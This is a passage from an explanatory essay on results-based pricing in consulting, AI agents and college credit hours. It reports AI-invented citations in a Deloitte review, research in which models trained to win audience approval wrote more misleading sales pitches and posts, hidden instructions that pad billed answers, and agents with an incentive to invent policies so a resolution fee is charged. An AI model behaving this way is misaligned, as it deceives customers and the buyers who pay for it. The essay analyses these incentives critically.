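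Leaving out difficult inmates at first is a reasonable way to test a new procedure. But neither McKinsey nor the city mentioned that these inmates had been left out when Ponte presented the firm's figures to the jails' oversight board in November 2015. By McKinsey's own measures, violence across the jails had risen by nearly 50 per cent since the firm started work.

In a contract for savings, the client has a reason to dispute an exaggerated figure, because it raises the fee. But at Rikers, city officials faced a lawsuit and public anger, and wanted good news as much as the consultants did. A client in that position shouldn't certify the results. The court-appointed federal monitor, who was already in place, would have been a better choice. Corrections1 notes that none of the monitor's reports contain the 70 per cent claim.

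The city could instead have tied the fee to violence across all its jails, so that McKinsey would have gained nothing by choosing compliant inmates for one unit. But consultants have little control over guards' behaviour or how many people the courts send to jail. McKinsey would probably have demanded a much higher fee to accept that risk, or refused the contract.

### Washington asks for results

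In 2025 the US government tried to make results-based contracts much more common. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of its purchasing, first wrote to its ten highest-paid consulting firms, including Deloitte and Accenture. FedScoop's *‘Unimpressed’ GSA gives consulting firms new deadline in quest to terminate contracts* reports that GSA called their proposed savings "insulting". GSA told the firms to make contracts "outcome based" and consider sharing savings, and threatened to give competitors the work of any firm that didn't cut costs dramatically.

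In June GSA wrote to strategy consultants. Its letter, *Federal Consultant Contract Review and Assessment* (2025), said that essential contracts "must transition to outcome-based pricing tied to quantifiable deliverables". A firm that thought this impossible for a particular contract had to explain why.

A deliverable is usually an output rather than an outcome. *Outcome-Based Contracting Reorients Government IT Acquisition Around Public Value and Mission Results*, from the Federation of American Scientists, also draws this distinction. A consultant hired to speed up benefit payments could satisfy GSA's wording by charging a fixed price for each report, even if no one's benefits arrived sooner.

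A GSA employee told Fox Business that firms in the first round had offered $33 billion in savings, partly by ending contracts and partly by moving others to outcome-based deals (Fox Business' *Government agency slashes more consultant contracts it says will save taxpayers billions*). Because the total includes cancelled contracts, it doesn't show how well results-based pay works. GSA also warned strategy firms that it would not consider their submissions credible without meaningful cuts. It was therefore mainly demanding lower prices, which an agency can get without measuring outcomes.

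### A faulty report and a cheaper audit

Some consulting work has no outcome that could sensibly set the fee. In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. If Deloitte had earned more for approving the system, or for finding faults in it, readers would have had reason to doubt the review.

The department instead paid for a report, which contained serious errors. Paoli (2025) describes references to academic papers that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, apparently produced by AI. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, or roughly 22 per cent. It also issued a corrected version with a note, quoted by Region, that the changes did not affect the findings or recommendations. The department likewise said that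 the substance of the review remained.

If the findings were sound, a 22 per cent refund seems fair for bad references, but it is a weak deterrent. Suppose checking every reference costs a firm A$5,000, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will notice if it doesn't. The expected refund is 5 per cent of A$97,000, or A$4,850, so the firm saves money by not checking. The embarrassment probably hurt Deloitte more than the refund did, but a less famous firm might not attract the same attention.

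Audits have the same problem, and accountants' ethics rules ban fees that depend on an audit's result. A client who wants to benefit from AI therefore has to negotiate a lower price. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026) reports that KPMG International, which coordinates the national partnerships of one of the world's largest accounting firms, told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on its savings from AI and threatened to replace it. The audit fee fell 14 per cent, from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025.

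AI was only one of KPMG's arguments. The firm also said its accounts were fairly simple and Grant Thornton knew them well after several years, so the 14 per cent can't all count as a saving from AI. Both firms declined to discuss the negotiations. Grant Thornton said its fees reflected the cost of its technology as well as its people. KPMG said AI could also add costs, and would probably affect audits mainly by improving their quality.

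KPMG's own clients could now make the same demand, but few seem to have succeeded so far. In a survey published in November 2025, average audit fees had risen in all but one of the European countries covered.

### Paying less for the same work

Clients may also pay a consultant less simply because he used AI, even if his work is just as good. In *The AI Penalization Effect*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) ran 11 experiments on how people pay workers who use AI. In one, participants set real bonuses for workers whom the researchers had randomly labelled as having used AI or not. Those labelled as AI users received an average of $2.28, and the others $3.27. Because the labels were random, differences in quality can't explain the 30 per cent gap. Participants did not penalise workers who had help from another person.

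*The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 13 studies with 4,956 people. Participants paid AI users less, partly because they thought these workers had put in less effort and partly because they gave them less credit for the main ideas. Workers who kept the creative part of the job recovered most of the lost pay. Contracts that ruled out pay cuts for using AI also reduced the loss. One of the researchers, Christoph Riedl, says in The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* that managers who hear only that someone used AI tend to assume the AI led the work. A consultant who discloses AI use should therefore explain which parts he did himself.

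Other experiments suggest that this reaction is hard to overcome. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes a field experiment in which workers relied less on AI when a manager would see how much they had used it. The researcher then asked some of these workers to rank 20 others by how well they expected them to do in a second job, and paid them for accuracy. They ranked heavier AI users lower, even though they had just been through the same kind of assessment. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants gave up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had used a language model.

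HFS's survey suggests that companies buying consulting also care about effort, even though they have more at stake than people handing out small bonuses and more reason to care about what they get. Asked what shaped their pricing preferences, 47 per cent of buyers chose fairness and alignment with effort, while 37 per cent chose business outcomes. HFS also asked how they would like to share the gain when AI makes a project cheaper. Eighty-five per cent liked cutting the price in proportion, to about $50,000, while only 62 per cent liked paying close to $200,000 for clearly delivered outcomes, however the firm achieved them.

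## AI agents priced by the token or by the resolved case

An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, has no working hours to bill. Its seller can charge for the computing it uses or for the results it delivers. Companies that make language models mostly charge for computing. Several companies that sell customer-service agents built on those models charge for each problem the agent resolves.

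### Tokens as billable hours

Language models read and write text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, numbers or symbols. The seller charges a fixed price per token. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, a 1,500-word memo of about 2,000 tokens costs 2 cents. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the buyer pays for that too. If a model spends 20,000 tokens reasoning about the memo, the total rises to 22 cents, and the buyer can't easily tell whether the extra reasoning made the memo better.

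Tokens measure input, as a lawyer's hours do. A seller who charges by the token earns more when a model uses more tokens for the same work. A buyer who compares only the price per token may choose a cheaper model that uses three times as many tokens. Token counts should be more reliable than a lawyer's time sheet because a computer records them, although the seller owns that computer.

### Bills the buyer can't check

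A seller can divide the same text into tokens in more than one way. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The seller could instead report four tokens ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus") and double the charge. A dishonest seller could even win customers by cutting its price per token by 20 per cent while reporting 25 per cent more tokens.

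As a safeguard, sellers could be required to disclose how likely the model was to choose each token, so that buyers could challenge an implausible split of the text into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest plausible split is computationally hard, but they also wrote a simple procedure that finds a profitable one. With a small Llama model set to write unpredictably, as for creative writing, the procedure overcharged by up to 11.2 per cent when the model could choose from almost all likely tokens. Under two stricter limits on the model's choice, the overcharge fell to 1.8 and 0.28 per cent.

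The proposed remedy is to charge by the character, so that "Damascus" costs the same however the seller divides it into tokens. A seller that charges $10 per million tokens and averages four characters per token could charge $2.50 per million characters and keep roughly the same average profit. It would lose money on a few answers, especially in languages where each token holds fewer characters.

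Auditors could also check the bills. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test that compares the reported token count with the number of tokens the model would normally use for the same text. The test caught misreporting within about 70 answers and kept the risk of accusing an honest seller below 5 per cent, but the auditor needs access to the model's probabilities. Buyers often can't see the reasoning they pay for. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that audits can't guarantee honest bills when they rely on the seller's own evidence.

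A seller can still pad answers when token counts are accurate or prices are per character, because the model really does write all the text on the bill. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested five ways of doing this without telling the buyer, such as adding a hidden instruction to explain more. Each made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.9 percentage points.

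Chen and colleagues also devised a test in which the buyer sends each question twice, once as normal and once with a request for a longer answer. If the seller is already stretching the answers, the request makes little difference. The test flagged 7 of 15 third-party services that sold access to OpenAI's models.

They don't treat this as proof of deliberate padding, and the results give further reason for caution. Six of the seven services only just reached the threshold. All seven sold newer models, while none of the four services selling the older GPT-4o mini failed the test, so the explanation may be that newer models react differently to a request for length.

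*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), an audit of ten commercial resellers, provides firmer evidence of wrong bills. Eight charged what their published prices implied for GPT-4o, but one charged 7.6 per cent more and another 62.8 per cent more. Some also seemed to be substituting other models. At one reseller, only 13 per cent of the answers sold as GPT-5 looked like GPT-5's, compared with 97 per cent when the researchers bought directly from OpenAI.

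None of these studies found a large model maker overcharging. Small resellers have less reputation to lose, so buyers have more reason to check them. A spending cap limits the buyer's losses with either kind of seller, but it can't show whether the seller padded the answers.

### What counts as a resolution

A company that charges per resolved case usually pays for the tokens itself, so it has no reason to waste them. But it needs a rule for deciding when the agent has solved a problem, and many customers end the conversation without saying whether it did.

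Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution for its agent, Fin. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines a resolution as a conversation in which the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory or "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". The buyer therefore pays $0.99 when a frustrated customer just leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. When Fin runs on another company's help desk, 24 hours of silence counts as a resolution under Fin's terms. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin only greeted the customer or asked a question that went unanswered.

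This is looser than some descriptions of the price. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes a fee that buyers pay only when a customer confirms that the answer worked.

Zendesk has a stricter rule. If the customer "did not request further assistance" for 72 hours, a language model evaluates the conversation, and Zendesk charges only if the model classifies the problem as solved by the AI agent. In 2024, Zendesk counted some automatic replies as resolutions just because the customer had been silent for 72 hours. In May of that year, a customer asked in Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* why the company was counting conversations where "the user just left".

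The new check is an improvement, but Zendesk controls it and has a financial interest in the result. The language model also receives only the conversation. If the agent confidently tells a customer to restart his router and he leaves the chat, the transcript can't show whether the router worked afterwards.

Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) shows how a success rate can rise without any change in the service. Since May, the reported rate has included conversations that failed the check, although Zendesk doesn't charge for them. If 450 of 1,000 conversations pass the check and another 150 fail it, the reported rate rises from 45 to 60 per cent.

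Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for its Help Agent, introduced in 2026. To count as resolved, according to Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, a conversation must have at least two turns and the customer's final feedback must be "not explicitly negative". It must also end without a transfer to a person, unless the final feedback is explicitly positive. If the customer goes silent, the conversation counts as resolved after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on a call. Martin asked whether that included someone who closed the tab and went to a competitor. A Salesforce executive replied that the company had "no visibility into why or what they do next".

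Sierra, another seller of customer-service agents, charges for results such as a resolved conversation, an extra sale or a customer persuaded not to cancel. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* says that "in most cases" an unresolved conversation costs nothing, but doesn't define a resolution in detail. A prevented cancellation needs an especially careful definition, because if the contract counts everyone who starts to cancel and doesn't finish, Sierra earns more when cancelling is tedious.

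### The price of a solved problem

Suppose the seller of a company's AI agent counts 600 conversations as resolved, but in 150 of them the customer gave up. At Fin's advertised price of $0.99 per resolution, the company pays $594 for 450 solved problems. That is $1.32 per solved problem, a third more than the advertised price.

The next table applies other prices to the same conversations. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* also lists a flat price of $2 per conversation and a price that works out at $0.10 per action, such as looking up an order. The last row assumes two actions per conversation.

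| Price | Total for 1,000 conversations | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| $0.99 per resolution | $594 | $1.32 |
| $2 per resolution | $1,200 | $2.67 |
| $2 per conversation | $2,000 | $4.44 |
| $0.10 per action | $200 | $0.44 |

Paying for results can therefore cost much more than paying for activity when the questions are simple. With these numbers, paying Salesforce per resolution is cheaper than paying per action only if the average conversation takes more than 12 actions. The price per action excludes some data charges that the price per resolution includes. But a buyer who pays per action pays even if the agent solves nothing.

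At Fin's price, the 150 abandoned conversations add only $148.50 to the bill, but they could cost the company far more in lost business. Losing ten customers worth $100 each would cost more than the whole bill. The seller's incentive is the more serious problem, because the seller usually earns nothing if the agent transfers a struggling customer to a person but gets paid if the agent keeps him talking until he gives up.

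Charging only when customers confirm that the agent helped would end payment for cases where the customer never replies, but many satisfied customers don't reply either. If only 200 of the 450 satisfied customers confirmed, the seller would have to charge $2.97 per confirmed resolution to earn the same $594. The seller would also have a reason to make the agent pester customers for confirmation.

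### Training AI to win

A seller paid by results can train its agent to produce more of whatever the contract measures. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this kind of training on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which wrote sales pitches for electronics, statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of a message. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, chose the one they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model on the winner. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

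The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on new products, candidates and stories. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for the second method. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that training had no effect. "Misleading" refers to misrepresentation of the product in sales pitches and to disinformation in the other two tasks.

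| Task and model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Simulated buyers preferred the trained models' messages, and real people chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

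The headline figures make the effect sound larger than it was. The reported 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media was for Qwen, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts, while Llama's disinformation fell. El and Zou's summary also pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more often, so the false claims don't seem to have persuaded buyers.

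El and Zou didn't test customer service, and much stronger models may respond differently to such training. But training that rewards resolutions would favour invented answers unless someone checked them. If an agent admits it doesn't know a shop's refund policy, the customer will probably ask for a person and the agent's seller will earn nothing, but if it invents a policy, the customer may leave satisfied and the seller will collect its fee.

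### Refunds, feedback and audits

Intercom cancels the charge if a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. If 60 of the 150 customers who gave up returned this way, the bill would fall by $59.40. Intercom doesn't cancel the charge if the customer phones instead, and it may charge again for the same problem if the customer starts a new conversation. A buyer could ask for a refund whenever the same customer raises the same problem through any channel within, say, a week.

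Customer feedback also helps, but only if the contract treats a customer's silence as missing information. Salesforce counts silence as a success once the conversation has had two turns. In a dispute, Salesforce can provide transcripts to show that it applied its rules correctly, but that doesn't establish whether the agent solved the problem.

A better check is to audit a random sample. Sher explains how Intercom's buyers can find every conversation they paid for. In the example, the company could pick 100 of the 600 billed conversations at random and have its own staff contact the customers. If 25 still had the problem, the true share would probably be between 17 and 33 per cent. A contract that cut the bill by the 25 per cent found in the audit would lower it from $594 to $445.50, or $0.99 for each of the 450 problems the agent actually solved. Some customers won't answer, though, and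 those who gave up may be the hardest to reach.

### Which prices sellers have kept

Salesforce has kept adding ways to charge for AI agents. It first charged $2 per conversation, which some customers criticized. In May 2025, Salesforce (2025) introduced credits that buyers spend on each action and described them as aligning "cost with business outcomes", although an action is at best an output, not an outcome. Salesforce compared the change to paying $300 an hour for a lawyer and $30 an hour for a teenager to mow the lawn. In August 2026 it was selling agents by the action, the conversation, the resolution and the employee.

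Zendesk still charges by the resolution, but in May 2026 it stopped charging for the automatic replies it used to count as resolutions after 72 hours of silence. Sierra still advertises payment for results, though Fin, a competitor, reports in *Sierra AI Pricing* that some of Sierra's contracts combine this with other charges. Model makers still generally charge by the token, so a company that sells resolutions bears the risk that a difficult case will use more tokens than expected.

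In March 2026, Intercom widened what its $0.99 price covers from resolutions to "outcomes", which also include actions that the buyer has set Fin up to perform. Buyers also pay $0.99 when Fin follows a set procedure and hands the customer to a person, whether or not that person solves the problem. When Fin screens potential customers for a sales team, Intercom charges $9.99 for each one Fin accepts and $0.99 for each one it rejects. The buyer sets the criteria, but Fin applies them, and Intercom earns about ten times as much for each acceptance.

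## The college credit hour

An American college both teaches a student and decides whether he has passed, much as the sellers of AI agents count their own resolved cases. It measures his progress partly by time, in credit hours. Each credit hour stands for one hour in class and two hours of study outside it every week for a term, and a bachelor's degree requires about 120 of them. Nobody supervises the study hours, and AI can now do much of the work that used to fill them.

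### From professors' pensions to student aid

In 1905 the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie gave $10 million to fund pensions for college professors. The foundation that ran the fund had to decide which institutions were really colleges, since many taught at the level of a high school. It required them to admit only students who had completed 14 "units" of high school work, each representing about 120 hours of class in one subject. Colleges wanted the pensions, so they adopted the requirement, and high schools began counting units. In 1910 the engineer Morris Cooke, in a report for the foundation, proposed a similar "student hour" for comparing how efficiently colleges taught. Neither Cooke nor the foundation designed these units to show what a student had learned.

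Today a student normally must take 12 credits a term to count as full-time for federal aid. A student who takes nine gets 75 per cent of a full-time Pell Grant, the main federal grant for students from poorer families. Colleges also use credits to set tuition, the length of degrees and professors' workloads. A professor who owes 12 credits of teaching a term might teach four three-credit courses, whether each has 15 students or 200.

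Accreditors, private bodies that review colleges, are supposed to check that a college awards credits sensibly. Students can't get federal aid to attend a college unless an accreditor has approved it. The Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026) puts that aid at more than $100 billion a year.

Awarding more credits for the same teaching is another form of padding, and a college that charges by the credit has a reason to do it. The Department of Education wrote a federal definition of the credit hour in 2010, after its inspector general criticised an accreditor for approving a college that gave inflated credit for short courses.

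### Thirty unsupervised hours

Under the federal definition, a college decides how much work a credit represents, but the amount must reasonably approximate at least one hour of class and two hours of outside work a week for about 15 weeks. An equivalent amount of work over a different period also qualifies.

| | Class hours | Outside hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credit | 15 | 30 | 45 |
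| Three-credit course | 45 | 90 | 135 |
| Bachelor's degree (120 credits) | 1,800 | 3,600 | 5,400 |

Long before AI, students studied less outside class than the credit hour assumes. A student taking 15 credits is supposed to study for 30 hours a week, but the economists Philip Babcock and Mindy Marks found that full-time students reported about 14 hours in 2003, down from 24 in 1961. Still, somebody had to spend at least some time writing the essays and solving the problems. A student can now skip that work by giving the assignments to a language model.

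That leaves class time, if anyone takes attendance, and whatever work the student does under supervision. The supervised work may count for little in his mark. Suppose one student does his own homework and another hands in homework done by AI.

| | Homework | Supervised exam | Mark if homework counts for 60% | Mark if homework counts for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does his own work | 70 | 75 | 72 | 74 |
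| Hands in AI's work | 95 | 45 | 75 | 55 |

When homework counts for 60 per cent of the mark, the student who learned less gets the better mark, and both students get the same credits. Giving the exam more weight puts the student who learned more ahead, without any change to the credit hour.

When an online course has no class to attend, colleges rely on records of "academic engagement", such as taking a quiz or joining a discussion. Logging in doesn't count. But an AI agent that can browse the web can take the quiz and post in the discussion, so these records may not show that the student took part.

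Some vocational programmes use clock hours instead. *Department of Education’s Proposal to Modernize its Definition of Online Distance Learning* quotes the Department's statement that the clock hour "never included the concept of out-of-class work". AI therefore undermines clock hours less in a physical classroom, where an instructor can see who is there, although they still record only attendance.

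The credit hour can also require more time than a student needs, if a good AI tutor helps him learn in 15 hours what used to take 30. A college that looks only at hours or finished homework can't tell him apart from the student who learned nothing.

### What students learn when AI helps

The best-known evidence that students can complete homework without learning from it comes from a Turkish high school. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 there. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had information from teachers about the problems and instructions to give hints instead of answers. According to PsyPost, the trial ran in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, and had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed the topic, the students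 practised with or without AI, and then everyone took an exam without it.

According to the abstract reproduced in downes.ca's *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 per cent. On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base did 17 per cent worse than those who had never had AI. These changes are relative, so if the students without AI had scored 30 out of 100 both times, GPT Base users would have scored about 44 in practice and 25 on the exam.

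Students who used GPT Tutor largely avoided the harm, but they did only about as well on the exam as students without AI, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to learning with either version. The trial was short. GPT-4 also often got the maths wrong, which newer models would rarely do at this level. Better answers might help students who read the explanations, but they would also make copying more tempting.

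College students seem to take similar shortcuts. FutureEd, a think tank at Georgetown University, cites an Anthropic report that many of them appear to use the company's model, Claude, to get answers. FutureEd also covers *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper on maths students whose title sums up the worry.

AI did help in a larger trial with university students. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. These included tutors that asked for a student's reasoning before helping, unlimited practice questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers randomly chose which classes started using AI at once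 and which waited a term, and compared each class's exam results with those from earlier years.

The exams were mostly on paper, in person and without AI. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers analysed individual students and by 0.26 when they analysed whole classes. The first figure would move an average student to about the 63rd percentile, but its range of uncertainty is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59.

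Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which students did worse with generic chatbots or centrally designed tools, though they note that much of this research covers a single course or lasts only hours or weeks. They believe their tools worked because instructors designed them for their own students. This is plausible, and two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, also worked on the Turkish trial. However, no class in the new trial received a standard chatbot, so the explanation relies on comparing studies with different students, models and exams. The researchers also excluded classes whose instructor, curriculum or exams changed substantially during the trial, which could bias the result if adopting AI prompted some of those changes.

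Exam scores rose, but records of attendance, completed homework and time spent online showed no significant change. A credit hour is supposed to represent much the same things as those records. In Turkey, practice scores rose while learning fell. Both results favour basing credit on supervised exams.

### Credit for demonstrated skill

In principle, competency-based degrees give a student credit for showing that he can do something, however long it took him to learn. The largest provider is Western Governors University (WGU), a non-profit online university founded by a group of state governors in 1997. Its students pay a flat fee for each six-month term and can take as many courses as they can pass. One employee coaches the student through the degree, another teaches the subject when he needs help, and a third marks his work.

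Suppose a term costs $4,000 and a degree takes 120 credits. A student who earns 12 credits a term needs ten terms and pays $40,000, while one who earns 30 needs four terms and pays $16,000. At a college that charges by the credit, both would pay the same. WGU earns less from a student who finishes quickly, so it has no immediate reason to rush students, although a reputation for easy tests could attract more of them.

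WGU still converts its courses into credit-hour equivalents, partly because federal aid depends on them. Since 2006 the law has allowed "direct assessment" programmes, which measure learning instead of counting hours. These programmes must still state their equivalent in credit hours so the government can calculate the aid. The Carnegie Foundation now wants to replace the measure it created, and has been working with the testing company ETS on ways to assess skills.

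Some students say online that they finished a WGU degree in one term, and a few say they did it in weeks, though many had transferred credits from elsewhere. But suppose a student transfers 75 credits and earns the other 45 in ten weeks. By the federal definition, those 45 credits represent 2,025 hours of work, or about 200 hours a week, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

He obviously didn't put in the hours. He may have worked in the field for fifteen years and already known the material, in which case he is the kind of student competency-based degrees should help. Or the tests may have been too easy, or AI may have done the work. A college could find out by retesting a random sample of its fastest students under supervision six months later and comparing their results with those of slower students. Outside exams provide another check. WGU's nursing graduates take the same licensing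 exam as everyone else, and its technology degrees include certificates from industry bodies that don't depend on WGU's tuition.

### Who watches the exam

WGU assesses students mainly through exams and through papers or projects. During an exam, a supervisor checks the student's identity and watches him through a webcam. He completes papers and projects unsupervised, so AI can help with them as easily as with homework at any other college. A competency-based degree with many such projects is in one way more vulnerable to this than an ordinary degree, because it doesn't also count hours in class.

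Supervising exams by webcam isn't very secure either, since a student can hide a second device or use software that the supervisor can't see. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a large professional body based in Britain, announced at the end of 2025 that it would stop most remote exams from March 2026 because cheating was outpacing its safeguards. In-person exams are safer but inconvenient for the working adults and rural students whom online colleges were meant to serve.

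In-person oral exams are harder to fake and let an examiner ask how the student reached his answer. But examining 100 students for 30 minutes each takes 50 hours, more than the 45 hours a professor spends teaching a three-credit course. A college could instead question a random fifth of the students about the projects they handed in, which would take ten hours and give everyone a reason to understand their own work.

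Giving exams more weight would again leave important work unmeasured, since a two-hour test can't show whether a student can plan a research project or improve an essay over a month. Colleges could keep long projects, let students use AI on them, and give credit only to those who can explain and extend the work under supervision.

### The $713 million audit

Federal law also requires an online course to include "regular and substantive interaction" between students and instructors. Otherwise, the government treats it as a correspondence course, the modern version of studying by post. A college loses access to federal aid if half or more of its students take correspondence courses. Congress set this limit because some correspondence schools had collected aid for courses that offered little teaching.

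In September 2017 the Education Department's inspector general concluded that WGU had broken the limit. The auditors examined 102 courses in its three largest programmes and found that 69 were not designed to provide enough interaction. About 62 per cent of WGU's students had taken at least one of them. The auditors didn't count the coaches as instructors, because they weren't teaching the subject, and they gave little weight to teachers who only answered when a student asked for help. They recommended that WGU repay about $713 million, all the federal aid it had received in a little over two years.

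WGU replied that the law had never defined regular and substantive interaction and that the auditors had misunderstood how it divided up a professor's job. In January 2019 the Department declined to ask for the money, citing the unclear rules and WGU's reasonable efforts to follow them. The auditors had judged the courses by how much contact their design required, so neither the audit nor the decision established how much WGU's students had learned.

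The Department then defined the terms, and the definitions took effect in July 2021, according to WCET (2021), an association for digital learning in higher education. One university's policy, GCSU Senate's *Distance Education Policy* (2026), applies them by requiring the instructor to start the interaction, on a predictable schedule, and to do at least two of several things, such as teaching directly, commenting on students' work, answering questions and leading a discussion. The Department also explained that working with AI or adaptive software can count as academic engagement but not as interaction with an instructor, so a college can use an AI tutor, but not to meet the interaction requirement.

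The interaction rule protects students from paying college prices for a chatbot, but it is still a rule about inputs. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, to a human tutor, an AI tutor or no tutor. It found that human and AI tutoring produced equivalent score gains on a second test whose questions the tutors hadn't seen. If the same held for a whole degree, the rule would make colleges pay for human teaching that taught students no more than AI would. But preparing for a standard test is a much narrower task than earning a degree, and people who sign up for test preparation are probably more motivated than a typical first-year student.

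### The 2026 accreditation rules

In April 2026, the Department was preparing to rewrite its rules for accreditors. Hall (2026), of the think tank Third Way, warned that month in *AIMing for Innovation and Student Protections in College Accreditation* that the Department might weaken the definitions of the credit hour, instructor and substantive interaction. Hall feared that colleges would cut teaching time and charge the same price. One professor could be the official instructor for thousands of students while software did the teaching. Students would in effect be paying for "study hall sessions or software subscriptions".

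The Department did not change those definitions. They are in section 600.2 of the federal regulations, which the August proposal did not set out to amend. Spitalniak (2026), in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*, reports that the final version, released on 29 October, made "no substantive changes" to the proposal and takes effect next July. A credit hour will still represent about 45 hours of work, and an online course will still need a human instructor.

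Accreditors will supervise credit hours less closely, though. At present a college needs its accreditor's approval to substantially increase the credits it awards for a programme or to change how it measures students' progress. According to Penn Hill Group's *Department of Education, Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization (AIM)* (2026), most colleges will only have to report such changes, normally within 30 days. Colleges on probation or in similar trouble will still need approval.

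Suppose a college charges $400 a credit and expands a certificate from 24 credits to 36 by adding assignments that students can finish with AI. Each student pays $4,800 more, some of it probably from federal aid, and the accreditor may learn of the change only afterwards. The new rules require accreditors to check that a programme's length suits its purpose, and the Department says it wants to stop colleges from stretching programmes to raise revenue. That check is more useful before students enrol.

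The rules also require accreditors to reduce unnecessary barriers to new models of education, including programmes of unusual length. WCET (2026) expects this to matter for online, competency-based and direct assessment programmes. The Department of Education argues that colleges have been slow to adopt cheaper ways of teaching because accreditors cared about the wrong things. In May it gave two examples, the number of books in a library and the date on a syllabus, and said the changes would "refocus accreditors on outcomes rather than inputs". Accreditors will look more closely at completion, licensing exams and what graduates earn compared with what they paid.

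The case for flexibility is strong where a college can show what its students have learned. Someone who already knows accounting shouldn't have to sit through 45 hours of it to get three credits, and an accreditor that insists on this is protecting colleges' income more than students. The case is weaker where the college sets its own unsupervised tests, because nothing then replaces the hours as evidence of learning. ACE's *Negotiators Pass Draft Rules to Overhaul College Accreditation* reports that the draft accreditation rules passed with 12 of the 14 negotiators in favor, while those representing students and veterans abstained.

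Accreditors will decide how much changes in practice. As Dowd (2026) points out, the rules apply mainly to them and will affect colleges when accreditors revise their own standards. The government is also making it easier for new accreditors to start and for colleges to switch accreditors. Competition could reward accreditors that let good competency-based programmes grow, or those that scrutinise colleges least. The Department of Education acknowledges that when it last loosened the rules, in 2019, it considered that colleges with poor results might look for more lenient accreditors, but few colleges of any kind switched.

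The definitions haven't changed, but Hall's concern about the professor with thousands of students remains because the interaction rule sets no minimum number of minutes. Spending two minutes every fortnight commenting on each of 1,000 students' work would take a professor about 33 hours. If AI drafted the comments and the professor spent 20 seconds approving each one, this would take less than six hours. Under the new rules, accreditors must evaluate whether a college has enough qualified faculty, but the rules don't specify how many students one professor can teach.

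## Judging colleges, teachers and researchers by results

The US Department of Education wants accreditors to judge colleges by outcomes. Tennessee began paying colleges for results in 1979, and some other states have done so since. School districts have judged teachers by students' test scores, and accreditors have judged vocational colleges by how many graduates found jobs. Most of the evidence on these policies predates AI. Researchers were already judged by an output, their published papers, which AI has made much easier to produce.

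### Paying colleges for graduates

More than half of US states have at some time tied part of their funding for public colleges to measures such as how many students graduate. *Performance-Based Funding in American Higher Education* (2020), a research review by Justin Ortagus and colleagues, found that these policies generally had no effect or a small positive effect on retention and graduation. It found stronger evidence of gaming and of reduced access for disadvantaged students.

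Jason Ward and Ben Ost found no evidence in 2021 that performance funding improved the main academic outcomes in Ohio and Tennessee, which tie nearly all their college funding to results. They studied these two states to test whether the others had paid too little for results, since most put only a small share of their funding at stake.

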